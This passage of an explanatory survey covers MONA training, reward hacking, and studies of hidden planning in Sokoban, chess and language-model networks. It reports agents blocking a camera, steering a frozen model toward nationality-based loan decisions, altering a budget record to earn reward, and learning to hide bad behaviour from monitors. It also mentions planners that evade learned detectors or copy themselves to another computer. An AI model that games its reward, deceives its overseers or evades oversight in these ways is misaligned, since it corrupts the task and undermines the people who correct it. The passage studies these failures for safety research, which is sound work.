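The researchers calculated approval as the expected return of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. They then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. They also varied the horizon, where a horizon of 1 is MONA and a horizon equal to the whole episode is ordinary training.

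With exact approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to push in any box, because the forecasts no longer led it reliably to the hole. It needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizons.

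An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

The range of safe horizons depended on how complicated the hack was. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. To choose a horizon this way, a designer would have to know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so *MONA* recommends a conservative estimate.

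A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a higher reward. In a small example the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly on the third.

They repeated the main comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, using ten runs per method. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, calculated the final rates from the released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*:

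| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

To test whether MONA avoided the hack only because its agents seldom came across it, the DeepMind researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the hack and then learned the intended behaviour, in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken. So MONA must have changed what training reinforced, as the theorem predicts.

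### When approval depends on outcomes

People are often poor at forecasting, so a developer might calculate the approval instead. One method that seems sensible is to let a frozen model finish the task after each action and use the final score as the approval for that action. The agent in training then can't coordinate with its future self, because a different model takes the later steps.

In the loan task, the researchers kept the horizon at one step but based the approval of each summary on the decision a frozen model made from it. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, and the hack returned.

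The travel example shows why. Suppose a frozen assistant always books the most expensive flight that the budget record allows. If the agent alters the record, the assistant books an expensive flight and the learned reward is 3. If the agent keeps searching instead, the booking is cheaper and the learned reward is 2. The agent therefore gets more approval for altering the record, even though it looks only one step ahead. The overseer's forecast of −0.5 had prevented this because it didn't depend on the mistaken reward.

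The same objection applies to process rewards that developers calculate by sampling continuations and checking the final answers, and to CollabLLM's scores, which come from simulated continuations of a conversation. Both methods make rewards depend on outcomes again.

*MONA* describes several ways to form approval. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action, which limits the agent to steps in plans that the overseers could carry out. Overseers can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognize a promising step in a plan they couldn't have produced.

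A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, would let the agent use more strategies. But it may predict a high score without revealing that the score comes from a hack. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary would let nationality affect the decision, and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

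Completing the task in an accurate simulator is closer to ordinary training. If the overseer takes the later steps, the agent can still lead the overseer to complete a hack by accident. If the agent takes them, a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary training, though an imperfect one gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the world that the simulator leaves out. If the overseer waits for the real result and divides the credit among the earlier actions, MONA no longer provides any protection.

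### A learned overseer

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task. A real developer would have to learn the approval from examples, and Heath's 2026 study made a first attempt at this. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded steps. One predicted whether the agent was on course for the intended behaviour, and the other whether it was on course for the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities:

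approval = P(intended behaviour) − P(hack)

The best run with this approval gave the result mentioned earlier, no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

That run used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's PPO experiments. Episodes could last up to 50 steps, so this was enough for only about 30 full-length episodes. Most settings also had only one run, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

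Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due more to weak training than to safe approval. One of the classifiers had also learned to recognize this hack from examples, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have. More training might also teach the agent to exploit errors in the classifiers. The study therefore does not show whether a learned overseer can be accurate enough to teach the task without bringing the hack back.

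### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. For example, a chatbot can earn a high rating with a single reply that tells the user what they want to hear. The researchers therefore recommend combining MONA with better oversight of individual steps.

Training with MONA also limits an agent's capability. A MONA agent can work faster than people, and it can propose an unfamiliar plan and explain it well enough to win approval. But it is unlikely to learn a strategy whose value no overseer can foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. This is purely a loss in Go, where the reward is exact. But when the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

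The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, because the potential harm from those systems was limited and developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward.

They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Training an agent for long-run reward against such a monitor can teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

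The case for waiting depended on reward hacking remaining easy to notice. By September 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reported that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways and increasingly cheat on tests. However, the language-model evidence for MONA comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. An agent taking hundreds of steps would need useful approval at each one, and results in Camera Dropbox suggest that its performance would depend heavily on the quality of the overseer's forecasts behind that approval.

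## Hidden planning and how predictable each design is

MONA changes which actions training reinforces, but it doesn't determine how the trained network works out what to do. An agent that is rewarded with approval one step at a time may still look many steps ahead to find the action that will be approved. People who expect that a greedy system doesn't plan could therefore misjudge what it will do.

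### Three senses of "not planning"

The claim that a system doesn't plan can mean that it was trained with a short horizon, so each action was reinforced only for its own score. It can also mean that the system runs without search, so no program compares sequences of actions before it acts. Or it can mean that the network doesn't look ahead internally, so it doesn't work out later actions while choosing the present one.

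Each of these can be true while the other two are false, as three imaginary chess programs show:

- Only the training horizon is short. A network learns to predict an engine's score for each single move. It gets good at this by working out the replies internally, and its developers then put it inside a tree search.
- Only the search is missing. Developers train a network on the results of whole games, and it picks each move in a single pass. During that pass, it works out the next few moves.
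- Only the internal look-ahead is missing. A network just adds up the values of the pieces on the board. Developers tune those values on the results of whole games, and a tree search does all the looking ahead.

Ngo's equivalence gives a theoretical reason to expect look-ahead even after training with a short horizon. Interpretability researchers can check whether trained networks look ahead by studying what happens inside them.

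### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network design called DRC plays the game well with no search and no built-in model of the rules. It learns by trial and error from long-run reward, and processes the board several times before each move.

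*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for plans in this network with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

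A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers tested whether changing the plan would change the behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. When they tried to make it push a box the long way, it did so in 56% to 81% of levels.

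In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design on hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed the actual push only 49% of the time, partly because the network resisted pushes that would ruin the level. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

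The agent also learned to pace in circles before pushing boxes, which gave it more time to compute. Its internal plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. Someone watching only its movements might have mistaken the pacing for a fault.

The two groups describe the planning differently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* found that it resembled a search from both ends, with some evaluation of routes. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign of such values but had low confidence in this result.

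Later work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network. Its designers built it without a world model, but the weights it learned for extending a route encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a model of the game's rules.

These agents show that a system can plan without search at run time, but they were trained on long-run reward, so they don't show what a short training horizon would have produced.

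### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is strongest with search, but its policy network also plays well without it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the policy network looks ahead internally. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not, because such puzzles are hard to solve by simple rules of thumb.

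If each player's turn counts as one move, the third move is the solver's second turn. A probe predicted the best third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers ran it on a slightly altered board and copied its activity for a single square into the run on the original puzzle. When they did this in one layer for the square where the third move would land, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

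They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. It contains 4,096 numbers that control how information flows between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower.

The puzzles were unusual because in 83% of them the opponent replied on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but that this depended heavily on the position.

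Internal look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) attributes the network's errors on "forgotten" puzzles to learned habits that override look-ahead, rather than to a failure of look-ahead itself. A developer who could read the network's look-ahead perfectly would therefore still mispredict some of its moves.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

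Language models are a closer test of a short training horizon. Their first stage of training scores only how well the model predicts each token from the text before it. Anticipating a later word can still help predict the next one, because the people who wrote the text often had that later word in mind.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku had gone through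 more than one stage of training, so the result doesn't show which stage produced the planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this into a strict definition. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word and to fit the preceding words to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Larger models rhymed couplets more than half the time, but seldom planned far ahead to do it.

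Other open models differ in ways that size alone doesn't explain. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme, the new rhyme appeared up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It almost never appeared in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar split between two smaller models, Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

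Probing alone would have suggested that all these models planned their rhymes at the line break. The evidence for internal planning in language models is therefore real but patchy, and it covers at most a dozen words, compared with the 50 steps in Sokoban.

### Models that reason at length

Models that write out their reasoning before answering fall between systems that run with search and systems that run without it. Such a model can propose an approach in its text, reject it and try another, though no outside program compares the plans. If all of its planning happened in the text, people could predict its actions by reading it.

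Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how much of the answer is present inside a model before its reasoning reaches it. They trained probes on 12 kinds of task. In one, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, at which point the probe's accuracy passed 90%. On easier tasks, the probe found an early hint of the answer, which the researchers attribute to rough pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

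Simple decisions can form much earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a software tool or answer without one. A probe predicted this choice before the model had written any reasoning, with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then pushed the model's internal activity toward the opposite choice. The strongest push changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction.

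In its written reasoning, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. But the steering continued while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that the early leaning would have determined the decision on its own.

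The two results are consistent if a model needs to write out its steps for a long calculation but not for a familiar yes-or-no choice. In that case, the text is a better guide to the calculation than to why the model chose to act. The worrying case for an overseer of the travel assistant is that it quickly decides to alter the budget record, then writes a fluent explanation of why the record needed correcting.

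None of these studies examined an agent trained with MONA or a similar method. One can reasonably infer from the other networks that such an agent could look ahead internally, but this has not been confirmed.

### Which design is easier to predict

Developers can inspect an explicit planner's plan before it acts. In the travel example, they could see a plan to alter the record, book the expensive flight and collect a learned reward of 3. They could also forbid any plan that included the alteration. A greedy policy shows only its next action, so developers need tools such as probes to find out which later actions it predicts.

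However, a planner's behaviour can change suddenly, without any new training, when a new action becomes available. Suppose the travel assistant at first has no access to the budget record. The planner searches for a cheaper flight because that has the highest learned reward available, 2. If the company then connects the assistant to its accounts, the planner immediately switches to altering the record. A policy that learned from approved actions has no examples of editing accounts, so it would probably carry on as before. This protection is weaker for a system that scores every available action and takes the best, because its score for an unfamiliar action may be badly wrong.

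Small changes in the reward can have the same effect. If two plans score 2.00 and 1.98, a planner always takes the first, but lowering the first plan's score by 0.04 makes it always take the second. A policy trained with a KL penalty responds more gradually. If the reference policy finds the two plans equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained policy chooses the first plan 55% of the time before the change and 45% after. The response is gradual because the policy stays close to the reference policy, not because it is greedy, so a policy trained on long-run reward also responds gradually if the penalty is strong enough.

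A readable plan may also be less informative than it looks. If a neural network supplies the score, developers can see which plan scored highest but not why. If the world model describes the future in a learned internal representation, they may not understand the plan either. The Sokoban network, by contrast, was not designed to produce a readable plan, but a probe predicted its box movements far ahead. Hidden planning can make a system more predictable once someone has found the plan, because a settled plan predicts later actions better than a set of unrelated habits does.

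This comparison is inferred mostly from how the designs work. The interpretability studies measured how well a probe predicts a network, not how well people predict a planner and a greedy policy on the same task.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun makes the best-known case for explicit planning in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes a system that uses a learned world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers fix part of the cost, and a trained network estimates the cost of later outcomes. LeCun has since argued that designers could add guardrails, which are extra cost terms that every plan must satisfy. These would apply whenever the system chose an action, whereas safety training for a chatbot covers only some of the prompts it will receive.

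In the travel example, a guardrail against altering records leaves plans worth 1 and 2, so the planner searches for a cheaper flight even though its reward for the expensive booking is still wrong. But the guardrail has to detect alterations, including indirect ones, such as asking a colleague to raise the limit. If it uses a learned detector, a planner that searches widely will tend to find the alterations the detector misses, just as it finds errors in a learned reward.

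Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that LeCun's proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved, and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cites this critique. His general objection, in *RL and Search Is a Terrifying Way to Build AGI* (2026), is that nobody knows how to code a cost function that would produce good real-world results if a capable system minimized it relentlessly. A learned cost function doesn't have to be written by hand, but it brings back overoptimization. For example, images that maximize an image classifier's output look bizarre to people.

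*Reward Function Design*, also by Byrnes, adds that a planner judges a new plan by its learned value estimate, which the true reward corrects only after the plan has run. If the plan was to edit the reward or copy the system to another computer, the correction may never take effect.

Experiments support the narrower part of this objection, since planners and other optimizers repeatedly found errors in learned scores. These experiments haven't tested LeCun's full proposal, a broadly capable planner with guardrails for real-world tasks.

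Byrnes has also explored a design that puts approval inside the planner. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), the agent rates each plan by what its overseer would think of it now, before the plan has had any effect. A plan to deceive the overseer might win approval later, but the overseer as they are today would reject it. Byrnes compares the agent to a person who admires someone honest and wouldn't want to win their praise by a trick.

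Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, this agent would depend on imperfect predictions of the overseer's ratings and be limited by what the overseer understands. Byrnes offers the comparison as a research lead, not a finished plan.

### Whether capable systems will have to plan

If Byrnes is right, developers may not have much choice between the designs. Byrnes argues that solving hard problems, such as landing on the moon, requires foresight directed at a goal. If a training method produced agents without long-term goals, Byrnes expects that developers would treat this as a defect and keep working until they fixed it. In this view, the most capable systems will learn from reward and use a world model to plan, as Byrnes believes the human brain does.

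The Sokoban results give this some support, because training on a task that rewards foresight produced internal planning that nobody had designed. But careless pushes are unusually harmful in Sokoban, so the results are little evidence about whether all difficult work needs the same kind of planning. Experiments on networks can't settle the prediction about developers, because it is a claim about incentives.

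Byrnes treats today's language models as a separate case because they choose actions mainly by imitating human text. The strongest evidence against the forecast would therefore be a system trained only by imitation or on step-by-step approval that carried out long, original projects as well as a planner. Researchers would also have to inspect the system's internals, because if it had learned to plan, it would support Byrnes's view that such work requires foresight.

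One reader of the 2026 essay on approval argued that Byrnes underrates imitation-based methods, citing GPT-5.4 Pro's solution of an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The solution seriously challenges any claim that such models can't do original work. But developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much imitation alone can achieve.
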